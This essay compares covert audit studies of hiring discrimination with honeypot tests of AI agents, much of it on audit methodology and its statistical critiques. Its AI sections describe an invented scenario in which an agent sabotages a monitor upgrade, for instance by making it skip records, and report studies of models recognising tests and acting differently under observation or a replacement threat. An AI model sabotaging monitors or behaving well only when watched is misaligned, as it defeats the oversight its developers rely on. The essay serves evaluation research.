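# What covert audit studies of discrimination teach about realistic honeypot tests for AI agents

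## How covert audits and honeypot tests work

An audit study is a field experiment that tests for discrimination by sending matched testers or applications to people who do not know they are being studied. Researchers have run such studies since the 1960s on employers, landlords, mortgage lenders and public officials. A honeypot test, a newer and less settled method from AI safety research, gives an AI agent a believable opportunity to misbehave without telling it that it is being tested. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that uses tools such as a code editor or a browser to carry out tasks over many steps. The two methods developed separately, but both depend on the subject not noticing the test, because it may behave differently when it knows someone is checking.

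### From live testers to fictitious résumés

Asking employers whether they discriminate reveals little. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, a handbook of the method, explains that after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination in the United States, employers who still discriminated had good reason to hide it, and some may not have been aware of it. Hiring records can also mislead, because employers see far more of an applicant than researchers with survey data do, and a racial difference in hiring might come from something only the employer saw. Audit researchers address both problems by supplying their own applicants. They control most of what the employer sees and try to vary only the trait they are studying.

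The older form of the method uses live people as applicants. For a 1990 audit, the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, recruited ten pairs of male students. Each pair had one Black and one white student of nearly identical age, education, experience and physique. Both applied for the same entry-level job and wrote down what happened. Across 476 advertised jobs, the white students got an offer 15% of the time and the Black students 5%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias*.

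*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes the problems with using live testers. No two people match in everything an employer might care about. Testers also know the study's purpose and do not need the job, so their own expectations can affect how they act in the interview. Live testing is so expensive that most studies can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

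A correspondence study is an audit study that avoids most of this by using written applications or emails from fictitious people instead of live testers. By Gaddis's account, two British researchers ran the first one in 1969, sending 256 applications to 128 job postings, and were already worrying about realism, down to the handwriting. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment made the written form standard. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, gathered 306 correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, with more than 900,000 fictitious applications in total.

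Bertrand and Mullainathan ran their study in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They took real résumés that job seekers had posted on two websites more than six months earlier, removed the names and contact details, and adapted each résumé for use in the other city, replacing a Boston school or employer, for example, with a comparable one in Chicago. They chose first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, picking those whose frequency differed most between Black and white babies, and then asked people in public places in Chicago, thirty for each name, what race the name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names, although they were distinctively Black in the birth records. Each applicant got a fictitious address on a real street and a telephone number with a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the appropriate race and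 sex.

For each newspaper advertisement, the researchers usually sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one résumé in each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. They then counted callbacks, which are positive replies such as interview invitations and the usual outcome measured in this literature. In total, they sent 4,870 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 advertisements. White-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and Black-sounding names 6.45%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5.

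That ratio is the famous "50% gap", which is easily misstated. White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, which means Black-sounding names got about a third fewer. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) overstates the gap by describing Black applicants as about 50% less likely to hear back. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, and the second increase could well be due to chance.

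Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured interview invitations rather than jobs or wages, that some employers may never have noticed the names, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work.

In a paired design, researchers send both versions of an application to the same employer. This measures discrimination across a market better than it does at any one employer. IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies* describes a Swedish experiment in which "Erik Johansson" and "Mohammed Said" both applied for 1,552 openings. Both got an invitation in 239 cases, Johansson alone in 217, Said alone in 66, and neither in the remaining 1,030. The callback rates are therefore (239 + 217) / 1,552, or 29%, for Johansson and (239 + 66) / 1,552, or 20%, for Said. The 66 employers who invited only Said show why it is hard to infer a motive from one employer's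 choice. All of their recruiters belonged to the majority population, and some may have overlooked the other application. *Correspondence testing studies* concludes that such data should not stand alone as evidence against a particular firm.

Pairing also carries a risk of detection, because the same employer receives two very similar applications. Detection here means that a human subject notices or suspects that an application is fictitious or part of a study. Partly for that reason, *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination*, an experiment in five European countries, sent each employer only one application.

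### A honeypot test of an AI agent

The term "honeypot" comes from computer security, where it means a system that its owners set up to lure and detect attackers. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* (2026), a post by Google DeepMind researchers, applies the idea to AI. The bait is a chance to do something that would serve a misaligned model's own goals but that a well-behaved model would have no reason to do in its work. The tester wants to measure the model's propensity, which is how often it acts this way when given the chance, rather than its ability to do so.

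In an invented example, a company uses a program called a monitor to read what its AI agents write as they work and flag signs of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. An engineer has prepared an upgrade that gives the monitor a newer, more capable model. A tester gives an agent the changed code and asks for an ordinary review, in which the agent checks the changes, fixes any bugs and suggests improvements. The request does not mention a test, and the tester uses a copy of the code so that no edit can reach the real monitor.

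Most of what the agent might do here is routine, such as correcting a misnamed variable and approving the upgrade. But the code monitors models like the agent itself, so an agent trying to reduce oversight could invent a reason to cancel the upgrade, or make a small edit that causes the monitor to skip every tenth record. The tester reads the edits, along with any reasoning the agent wrote down, and decides whether they amount to sabotage. This takes judgement, because an agent can also do a poor review by honest mistake. The tester then repeats the run from the same starting point. If four runs in a thousand contain sabotage, the measured propensity in this scenario is 0.4%. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, ran tests of this kind in Google's own research code.

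### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It is verbalised if the model's output mentions it, and unverbalised if only the model's internal activity or behaviour shows it. Papers use the term somewhat differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) use it for the ability to tell tests from real use, whether or not a model ever acts on it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), it refers to models whose reasoning or answers depend on signs of a test. The difference matters because a model could be very good at spotting tests and still behave no differently.

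Models can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues showed twelve models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. But the researchers asked these models directly, and an agent in the middle of a code review may never consider whether it is being tested.

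If a model does suspect a test, the result can be wrong in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, which falsely reassures the tester, or misbehave because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The DeepMind researchers saw both in simulated scenarios. Gemini models that recognised a test usually acted more safely, but sometimes they concluded that the test measured their skill at deception and that they should pass it. In *AutoHoney* (2026), a study with honeypots in four production codebases, awareness typically lowered the rate of scheming, with notable exceptions in which models took the bait anyway. So a tester who knows that a model was suspicious still does not know whether to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour up or down. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who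 declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### How far the two methods correspond

Vecchione and colleagues have drawn lessons from audit studies for audits of algorithms, mainly audits for discrimination. Comparing audit studies with honeypot tests goes further, and the pairings in the table are inferences, not findings from either field.

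| Audit study | Honeypot test | Where the parallel breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Model | An audit samples many employers, once or a few times each; a honeypot test samples one model many times |
| Application | Scenario (task, files, tools) | An employer has a life outside the application; the scenario is nearly everything the agent sees |
| Callback | Misbehaviour | A callback is plain to see; someone has to judge whether an edit is sabotage |
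| Detection | Evaluation awareness | A suspicious employer usually keeps quiet; a model sometimes writes its suspicion down |

The largest difference between the two methods is that an audit measures a gap between two groups, while most honeypot tests measure a single rate. Suppose a fifth of the employers in Boston and Chicago, otherwise typical, had recognized the résumés as fake and thrown away all four. The callback rates would have dropped from 9.65% and 6.45% to 7.72% and 5.16%, but the ratio between them would still have been 1.5.

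A honeypot test lacks the protection that a second group gives an audit. If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is *m*, and it recognises the test in a share *s* of runs and behaves perfectly in those, the tester observes a rate of (1 − *s*)*m*. With *m* at 1% and *s* at 80%, the observed rate is 0.2%. Detection can also distort an audit, because an employer who suspects one may take care to treat both applicants alike, which shrinks the gap. Honeypot builders can add a comparison too. *AutoHoney* used prompted model organisms, which are models with a hidden goal written into their instructions or surroundings, and varied the goal and the threat to see what affected the scheming rate. This comparison shows that the test can detect a scheming model, but it does not provide the value of *s* for an ordinary one.

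In other respects, testers of AI models are better off than audit researchers. They can give the same model the same task thousands of times, and the model often carries no memory from one run to the next, so suspicion in one run cannot affect another. Audit researchers have to worry about spillover, where one test item affects a subject's response to another. But a thousand runs of the monitor review reveal a good deal about that review and very little about other temptations, whereas 1,300 advertisements cover 1,300 different situations. Even without memory between runs, later models may learn about the tests by training on published descriptions of them. Employers can read about audits too, but few will have absorbed the whole literature.

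An employer who throws out an application leaves no notes, but many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester can sometimes read there that the model thought the files were fake. A model may still suspect a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues call written mentions of testing a lower bound on awareness, and point to earlier work in which models without a reasoning step mentioned it in under 1% of cases, yet did not obviously behave as though unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier trained on models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

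Anyone who wants to trust a honeypot result needs to know how realistic a scenario must be before an agent treats it as ordinary work. They also need to know how the measured rate changes when the agent notices the test, whether the tester can detect this, and how many tests are enough. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment shows that the number of tests needed can be large. They sent 1,029 résumés with women's names to sales jobs. The callback rate was 8.37% for white-sounding names and 6.83% for Black-sounding names, a ratio of 1.22, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.35). Honeypot builders are often looking for behavior much rarer than a callback, so they may need even more tests.

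## What a matched comparison can and cannot identify

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names at random to thousands of résumés, so the names almost certainly caused the gap in callbacks. It is harder to establish what employers took the names to mean, whether stronger résumés would have produced the same gap, or whether real applicants would have met it at the firms where they look for work. Critics of audit studies have raised all of these doubts, and each has a counterpart in honeypot tests.

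The most damaging critique came from Peter Siegelman and James Heckman, an econometrician who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. They had written a chapter for an Urban Institute book on audit studies. After seeing an advance copy, they told the editors that another chapter, on a study of 3,800 housing audits, had serious methodological faults. A co-editor wrote on On Think Tanks, a site about policy research institutes, that the Institute stopped distribution and brought in outside econometricians for a day of discussion. The first print run was destroyed, and Heckman and Siegelman rewrote their chapter and added a mathematical appendix.

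Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, restated the argument and tabulated three employment audits that used live testers. In Chicago, both testers got an offer in 22 of 197 audits, neither did in 147, only the white tester did in 19, and only the Black tester did in 9. Only the white tester got an offer in 46 of the Washington audits and 7 of the Denver ones, compared with 14 and 12 for only the Black tester. Heckman stressed that employers in Chicago and Denver had treated the two testers alike about 86% of the time, and wrote that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in such data. That reading is too generous to employers, because most of the equal treatment came from employers rejecting both testers, which an employer who had already filled the job would also do. In the 50 Chicago audits where at least one tester got an offer, employers chose only the white tester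 about twice as often as only the Black one.

The 15% and 5% cited earlier from the Los Angeles Times appear to be the shares of audits in which only one of the two students got the job. In the table, Heckman lists 438 audits for Chicago and Washington, the two cities in the Urban Institute's audit with ten pairs of students. Only the white student got the job in 15% of them, and only the Black student in 5%. Counting the jobs that both were offered, white students succeeded in 29% of audits and Black students in 19%.

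### A gap without discrimination

Heckman and Siegelman start from the fact that an employer either calls an applicant back or does not. Let *x* be the quality that a résumé shows, and *u* everything else about the applicant that matters for the job. The employer calls back when *x* + *u* exceeds some threshold *c*. A careful researcher gives both groups the same *x*. Even if *u* also averages zero in both groups, the design does not ensure that it is equally spread out in both.

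If *u* follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the callback rate is Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The table gives the rates for two groups that differ only in σ, assuming no employer discriminates.

| Résumé quality relative to the threshold (*x* − *c*) | Callback rate, σ = 1 | Callback rate, σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
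| −1 | 16% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 84% | 79% |
| +2 | 98% | 95% |

Unusually high and unusually low values of *u* are both more common in the group with the wider spread. An applicant with a weak résumé needs an unusually high *u* to pass the threshold, while one with a strong résumé fails only if *u* is unusually low. So a researcher who sent out weak résumés would conclude that employers favoured the group with the wider spread, while a researcher who sent strong ones to the same employers would conclude the opposite. The ratio between the two groups' callback rates is also largest where callbacks are rarest.

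Unequal spreads can also hide discrimination. Suppose employers mark down everyone in the wide-spread group by a quarter of a unit. With *x* one unit below *c*, that group's callback rate becomes Φ(−1.25/1.25), or 16%. The other group's rate is also 16%, so the study finds equal treatment even though every employer discriminates.

Correspondence studies remove the influence of live testers, whom the Urban Institute's trainers had told about the pervasiveness of discrimination. But Neumark (2012) pointed out in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that using written applications does not solve the problem of unequal spreads. An employer reading a résumé cannot see *u* either, so if all employers reasoned identically from the same résumé, they would all make the same decision. To get callback rates between zero and one, Neumark has to assume that employers differ in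 how much the hidden qualities matter to them, or that they guess at those qualities with some error.

Heckman complained that researchers rarely report how good their invented applicants were. Neumark doubts that they could, because they do not know the pool of real applicants. Researchers also have reason to avoid both weak applicants, who get too few callbacks for precise results, and very strong ones, whom employers may pass over as overqualified. In the simple formula, however, any callback rate below one half puts *x* below *c*. Bertrand and Mullainathan's rates were under 10%, so the remaining unknown in their study is which group had the wider spread.

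An employer who prefers a group because of its spread could still be said to discriminate. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic 2023) distinguishes taste-based discrimination, which comes from employers' preferences about identity, from statistical discrimination, in which employers use identity as a signal of productivity. A preference based on spread is the statistical kind. Neumark wants to separate it from other discrimination partly because the legal literature, as far as he knows, does not treat it as discrimination. His stronger reason is that the effect of spread is largely a product of the experiment. It depends on the narrow band of quality the researcher chose, whereas a penalty applied to every member of a group affects them wherever they apply. This reasoning is strongest if real applicants fall on both sides of the threshold. If most of them fall short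 of it, the group with the wider spread would have some advantage in the real market too.

### Neumark's correction

A single gap in callbacks isn't enough to separate a penalty from a difference in spread. Neumark showed that a study can separate them if it includes applicants of different quality, because the wider a group's spread in *u*, the more its callbacks depend on *u* and the less they respond to an improvement in *x*.

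Let *d* be the penalty, and let the majority group's spread be 1, which only fixes the units. Each callback rate corresponds to a position *z* on the normal curve, where Φ(*z*) equals the rate. This *z* is *x* − *c* for the majority and (*x* − *d* − *c*)/σ for the minority. When the researcher raises *x*, the majority's *z* rises by the same amount and the minority's by that amount divided by σ, so dividing the majority's rise by the minority's gives σ. The penalty is then the majority's *z* minus σ times the minority's *z*.

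In a hypothetical study, weak résumés get callbacks 15.9% of the time for both groups, while strong résumés get them 30.9% of the time for the majority and 27.4% for the minority. Moving from weak to strong résumés raises the majority's *z* by 0.5, from −1 to −0.5, and the minority's by 0.4, from −1 to −0.6. The ratio of spreads is therefore 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The penalty is 0.25, whether calculated from the weak résumés, as −1 − (1.25 × −1), or from the strong ones, as −0.5 − (1.25 × −0.6). A researcher who had sent only the weak résumés would have seen equal callback rates and reported no discrimination.

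The same arithmetic is less reliable with real data. Applied to Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates for weaker and stronger résumés, it gives a ratio of spreads above 3. That ratio depends almost entirely on a half-percentage-point rise for Black-sounding names between weaker and stronger résumés, which may be due to chance. Neumark instead used many details of each résumé at once, including experience, honours and special skills, and fitted a model that let the spread differ by race.

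He estimated that the spread for Black applicants was 1.15 to 1.37 times that for white applicants, depending on the sample and the controls. The ordinary analysis of the same data shows a callback gap of about 3 percentage points. In the corrected analysis, Black-sounding names lowered callbacks by 5 to 9 points because employers valued the applicants less, while the wider spread raised them by 3 to 6 points. On these figures, the original experiment understated discrimination.

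The corrected estimates are much less precise than the ordinary estimate of a 3-point gap, which has a standard error of 0.6. In the main analysis, they run from 5.4 to 8.6 points, with standard errors of about 4. None of the estimated ratios of spreads differed from 1 by more than chance could explain. The reanalysis is good evidence that unequal spreads did not create the whole gap, but weak evidence that the true penalty was two or three times as large.

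The correction also requires employers to value quality equally in both groups. If they give Black applicants less credit for the same honours degree, honours will raise Black callbacks less, and the method will wrongly attribute the difference to a wider spread. This could happen if the two groups attend schools of different quality, or if employers discriminate mainly against educated Black applicants. Neumark's partial check is that, if spread alone explains the weaker response, the ratio between the two groups' responses should be the same for experience, honours and every other detail. The data did not reject this, but the estimates were so noisy that the test was weak. He also simulated studies in which employers valued quality up to twice as highly in white applicants. The method still found no discrimination when there was none, and when there was some, it got the direction right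 but exaggerated the amount. He warns that the results are less clear-cut for other positions of the threshold. The method also assumes a normal distribution and a threshold rule for hiring.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to the ten studies they could find with suitable data. All 13 estimates for hiring showed discrimination before the correction, and only six did afterwards. Among Swedish employers, the gap against applicants with Middle Eastern names barely changed, from 9.5 to 10.2 points, and the estimated spreads were almost equal. In a Malaysian study, a 15-point gap against Malay applicants became an advantage for them, and their estimated spread was only 0.11 times that of Chinese applicants. A ratio that extreme raises doubts about the model as well as the original finding.

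Seven of the 13 results were lost, but some of these only became uncertain and did not show that employers treated people equally. For Pakistani and Greek applicants in Canada, the corrected gap was still large, but its margin of error had grown so much that the true gap could have been zero. The housing results all survived the correction. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord cares mostly about whether a tenant can pay, which a short message can convey, while an employer cares about many things that no application shows. If so, unequal spreads can distort the comparison less when an application supplies most of what matters.

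### What else a name conveys

Someone who reads "Jamal" on an application may infer the applicant's class, neighbourhood or schooling as well as race, though so far we have treated the name as a signal of race alone. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives a general account of this problem. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they lead readers to different beliefs about the trait under study but the same beliefs about everything else. In the paper's notation, the condition is *B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0) for every reader, where *B* is the reader's belief about some background feature and *Z* is the version of the text. Random assignment makes the readers of the two versions alike, but it does not ensure information equivalence, because the texts themselves can still lead readers to different beliefs about background features.

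Dafoe and colleagues' main example is a survey on war. Researchers describe a country that is developing nuclear weapons, call it "a democracy" or "not a democracy", and ask whether the respondent would support attacking it. Respondents who read "a democracy" are also more likely to place the country in Europe, so their lower support for an attack might be due to its assumed location. Dafoe and colleagues expect respondents to infer whatever tends to accompany the trait in the real world. The bias is therefore partly predictable, because whatever confounds an ordinary study of democracies and war should also confound the survey. Researchers can check for it with a placebo test, in which they ask about something the wording should not have affected, such as the country's location, and see whether the two groups answer differently.

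They tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details balanced beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. The most effective remedy was a scenario in which the country has the trait by chance, for reasons unrelated to anything else about it. This tended to balance all the background beliefs, though such a scenario can create other problems.

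Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, looked for the problem in an audit of American state legislators. In October 2018 they emailed 4,460 legislators, posing as a college student who wanted help registering to vote and using twelve names. Separately, they asked online workers what race, class and citizenship status they associated with each name. The names conveyed race well, with at least four in five raters identifying each Black or Hispanic name as intended and a larger share identifying the white names. But 45% of raters thought Jamal Gaines was working class, against 22% for Kobe Jefferson and 12% for Ethan Miller. For the Hispanic names, between 35% and 48% thought the person had not been born a citizen, even though the researchers had chosen English first names to avoid that impression. Replacing "Joe" with "Jose" raised the share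 who took the person for a non-citizen by another 19 points.

Legislators replied less often to names that raters saw as working class. Landgrave and Weller estimate that a drop in perceived class as large as the one from Ethan Miller to Jamal Gaines goes with a reply rate about 10 percentage points lower. The overall reply rate was a little under half. The pattern also appeared among names of the same race. But the comparison relies on only twelve names, so a few unusual ones could produce much of the pattern. The raters were also members of the public, because legislators would not answer questions about race. Other work on legislators has found no such class effect.

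A name-based audit shows that people with names like Jamal get worse treatment, such as unanswered emails, which harms them whatever the cause. But the audit cannot establish by itself how much of that treatment is a response to race and how much to class or supposed foreignness. Name-based audits of language models have the same limitation.

### Firms that applicants would avoid

Even a perfect comparison at every audited firm would not show how much discrimination people encounter. Heckman objected that audits cover the average firm, while the marginal firm determines the level of discrimination in the market. Suppose 30 of a town's 100 employers never hire Black applicants and the other 70 treat everyone alike. An audit of all 100 finds substantial discrimination. But if Black workers know which employers to avoid, and the 70 have enough jobs, no Black worker needs to face discrimination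 in hiring. Their pay depends on the employers they end up dealing with, down to the marginal one, which is the last whose vacancies they need.

The objection rests on the assumption that workers lose nothing by avoiding hostile firms. Onuchic describes a later model in which looking for work takes time. In that model, a Black worker who turns down an offer may spend weeks applying to firms that will never hire them, so it makes sense to accept a lower wage. Unprejudiced employers know this and can offer less. In such a market, the 30 hostile firms harm even people who never work for them, so an audit that counts those firms measures something that matters. Heckman is still right that the average gap across advertised jobs is not the gap a typical applicant experiences. To estimate the second from the first, researchers would need to know where people apply.

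### The comparison inside a honeypot test

Neither literature draws the parallels that follow. They are inferences from the debate over audits, and each holds only up to a point.

In the invented review of a monitor upgrade, the tester finds the record-skipping edit in four runs in a thousand. That rate alone doesn't show whether the agent was trying to weaken oversight or simply writes faulty code that often. A control scenario can help distinguish the two. The tester keeps the code, the request and the opportunity the same, but changes the documentation so that the program checks delivery records for typing errors, which an agent has no obvious reason to sabotage. If the edit also appears in three runs in a thousand there, most of the original four were probably mistakes.

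Audit researchers can change the name on a résumé and leave the rest alone, but a motive may run through many files, and each file the tester rewrites is another possible cause of a difference in the model's behavior. Heckman and Siegelman noticed that close matching makes the remaining differences more important, because employers choosing between otherwise equal applicants must rely on those differences. The same should apply to two scenarios that share every file but one. The control scenario may also contain a motive. Honeypot tests exist partly to find goals that nobody gave the model, and a model might have a reason to corrupt delivery records that the tester hasn't thought of.

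Information equivalence matters most when the tester adds a motive, as *AutoHoney* did when it varied the goal and the threat. Suppose a memo in the files announces that the company will replace the agent next week. The memo supplies a motive, but it may also make the agent suspect a test, because a threat of replacement next to an easy chance to prevent it is more typical of safety evaluations than of ordinary company files. Suppose also that an unsuspecting agent sabotages 0.2% of runs without the memo and 0.6% with it, and that a suspicious agent always behaves well. If the agent suspects a test in 10% of runs without the memo and 70% of runs with it, the observed rates are 0.2% × 0.9 and 0.6% × 0.3, which both equal 0.18%. The tester would see no effect, even though the threat tripled the rate among unsuspecting agents.

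The remedy that worked best in surveys suggests a way around this. Both versions could contain the same memo, announcing that the company will retire half of its agents this quarter and listing them by randomly drawn serial numbers. Only one version's list would include the agent's own number. Both sets of files should then look about equally staged, although a list that includes the agent's own number may still look planted. A tester could check this with a placebo test, by asking separate copies of the agent whether the files look genuine and comparing the answers across the two versions. Survey respondents' answers are a fair guide to what they had in mind while reading, but an agent's answers are less reliable because the question may prompt a suspicion that would not have arisen during the work.

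Heckman and Siegelman's threshold applies if *x* is the strength of the temptation, *u* is whatever varies between runs, and the agent acts when their sum exceeds *c*. Suppose two models have the same average inclination to misbehave, but the spread of *u* is 1 for the first and 1.25 for the second. If the temptation lies three units below the threshold, they misbehave in 0.13% and 0.82% of runs, respectively. The second model looks six times as bad only because its behaviour varies more between runs. If the temptation were strong enough that both usually misbehaved, the second model would look better. Honeypot tests usually measure rare behaviour, where differences in spread distort comparisons most.

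Testers should therefore vary the temptation, for example by changing how many records the edit would hide or how likely a human reviewer is to spot it. If the ranking of two models changes as the temptation changes, a test at one level would have been misleading. If the ranking stays the same, testers can compare how steeply each model responds and apply Neumark's arithmetic. His assumption of equal valuation is hard to defend for two different models, because the same change may not tempt them equally. It is more plausible for one model tested with and without a motive. The usable range is limited because a faint temptation produces no misbehaviour to count and a blatant one invites suspicion. Résumés have a similar limit, since an overqualified applicant might also arouse suspicion.

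However, the uncorrected rate may be more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model. Neumark could treat the effect of spread as largely a product of the experiment, but if a model sabotages more reviews because it is erratic, the extra sabotage is still real. The correction matters when the tester wants to explain why the rates differ, for example by claiming that one model has a stronger motive than another.

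The objection about average firms also applies to the choice of scenarios. A company may never let agents near its monitoring code, just as an applicant may stay away from a hostile employer. If a model sabotages 2% of reviews in a scenario that arises in one task out of 10,000, the expected rate is two in a million tasks. The honeypot provides only the 2%, and the scenario's frequency has to come from records of real use. The parallel is loose, because applicants choose where to apply and agents mostly take the work they are given. Within a long task, though, an agent chooses which files to open. A honeypot that places the opportunity in the file under review measures what the agent does once it has a chance to misbehave, but not how often it would look for one.

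## How audit researchers make applicants believable, and what happens when they fail

Heckman's and Neumark's arguments concern employers who believe every application is real. Convincing them takes slow, detailed work. *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* (Lahey and Beasley, 2016) describes that work for researchers planning their own studies.

### Building an applicant

Like Bertrand and Mullainathan, many researchers adapt real résumés for use in another job market, so that the invented applicant does not compete with the real one. However, many studies in the early 2000s drew on a government-run job bank whose résumés were often full of typing errors, and the ones that had been there longest tended to be the worst. Applicants based on these résumés were realistic, but only as weak candidates. Lahey and Beasley therefore advise looking at the résumés that a recent opening attracted,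 talking to hiring managers and reading current advice for job seekers. Current sources also help because an employer may take a ten-year-old layout as a sign that the applicant has not kept up.

The level of the qualifications matters too, for the reason Heckman gave. Researchers ran two similar experiments in Sweden. For the second, they raised the quality of their applications in three occupations, including accounting, and lowered it in three others, including construction. Swedish names got callbacks 12.8 percentage points more often than Middle Eastern ones. Under Neumark's method, the estimated spread of hidden qualities was 0.83 times as large for Middle Eastern names as for Swedish ones. If that is right, the researchers produced part of the gap by sending fairly weak applications, but a ratio this far from 1 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

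Lahey and Beasley's firmest rule is that researchers should not run a study if the detail that signals the trait being studied would not normally appear in an application. Employers routinely see graduation dates, which reveal an applicant's age, but American applicants are not supposed to state their age directly. A résumé that lists the number of children shows that the applicant is a parent, but also that she does not know what belongs on a résumé. IZA World of Labor raises the same worry about applicants who announce that they are gay or disabled. The rule means that audits cannot study some traits that people seldom disclose, even if employers act on them once they find out.

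What counts as unusual varies by country. German job seekers normally state their marital status, so Weichselbaumer (2013), in *Testing for Discrimination against Lesbians of Different Marital Status*, could identify an applicant as a lesbian by writing that she was in a registered partnership with a woman. Another version of the applicant had volunteered as a bookkeeper for a gay and lesbian organisation. Mentioning the organisation might have looked like a political statement, but an office worker has good reason to mention bookkeeping. The heterosexual applicants had kept the books of a cultural centre.

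German employers also expect many documents with an application. Besides a letter and résumé, the fictitious Julia Schulz had a photograph, a school report and a certificate from an office apprenticeship. She was 30 and still in her first regular job, which explained why she had no references from former employers. Changing her age would have meant producing another school report, so Weichselbaumer varied little apart from marital status and voluntary work, and applied only for secretarial and accounting jobs.

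Employers must also be able to reply, and researchers must be able to match each reply to an application. Ideally, every applicant has a separate telephone number and email address. When money is short, several applicants share a voicemail box. In one of Neumark's studies, no two applicants sharing a box had the same first name, so researchers could identify the résumé from a message that began "Hi Jennifer".

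Timing can expose a study as well. If a firm advertises twice and the same name applies again with a different work history, the employer will reasonably conclude that one of the résumés is false. The number of fake applications also matters, relative to the number of real ones. Lahey and Beasley think four fake applications of varying quality will probably have little effect on an opening with hundreds of applicants. But four strong ones for a job with twenty qualified candidates can bias the results and harm the company.

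### Template bias

Early studies often used a few complete résumés, perhaps eight, and changed only the names. This can cause template bias, where a result reflects one résumé and not the group the researcher wants to study. Suppose one résumé has a two-year employment gap and a typing certificate, and another has neither. If employers treat Black and white names differently only on the first, the researcher cannot tell whether the gap, the certificate, or the combination matters. The researcher also cannot tell how employers would treat an applicant with a different history.

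Mail merge, which fills the blanks in a form letter, produces more applications but leaves most of the text identical. Lahey and Beasley wrote a free program, Resume Randomizer, that assembles each application from parts. One slot might draw from many opening sentences, while another might stay empty a quarter of the time and otherwise hold one of four job histories. Later choices can depend on earlier ones, so that an applicant with a woman's name belongs to a sorority rather than a fraternity. The researcher can also make applications to the same employer share a feature or differ in it.

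The program records every choice, so with enough applications a researcher can estimate the effect of each résumé item separately and check whether it differs by race or sex. Random assembly also prevents an assistant from unconsciously giving the better résumés to one group. But it can combine details that no real person would have, so the researcher has to foresee each clash and write a rule against it.

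### Four emails to 118 loan officers

A plausible email can become implausible when a similar one arrives the following week. Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021) think this happened in a small study of American mortgage lending, which they describe in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*. They had planned the study as a pilot and found the addresses of 118 loan officers on bank websites, LinkedIn and business directories. Each officer got four emails asking for help with a mortgage, sent a week apart in random order. Two came from same-gender married couples, one male and one female. The other two came from different-gender couples, one written by the husband and one by the wife. The researchers counted any reply that arrived within two weeks and appeared to come from a person.

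| Round | Replies to different-gender couples | Replies to same-gender couples | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 |
| 2 | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 |
| 3 | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 |
| 4 | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 |

Over all four rounds, same-gender couples were 11.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply. Balfe and colleagues suspected that this figure was too low. Most loan officers would see nothing strange in an email from one same-gender couple in a month, but two would probably seem odd. The researchers therefore left out each officer's second same-gender email and everything sent after it, which raised the estimated gap to 15.6 points. When they also left out the remaining third-round emails, the gap rose to 27.2 points. First-round emails alone gave a similar but much less precise estimate.

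On their account, officers who became wary began by answering same-gender couples more often, to avoid looking prejudiced, but by the fourth week they were answering everyone less often. Together, these reactions would have hidden more than half of the discrimination.

Balfe and colleagues only inferred detection from changes in the gap, though, and the fourth round has other possible explanations. Officers may have tired of similar emails that never led to a loan. The season may also have mattered. The paper's description of the design dates the experiment to September and October 2018, but the notes to its results give the dates of the emails as 18 November to 10 December. If the later dates are correct, the two weeks allowed for the last reply ended on Christmas Eve.

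The simple average of the gaps in the table is about 21 points for the first three rounds, but about 11 points, close to the published estimate, when the fourth is included. The researchers' first restriction removes the whole fourth round, because by then every officer had received a second same-gender email. It therefore cannot separate the effect of a second same-gender couple from the effects of tiredness or the season.

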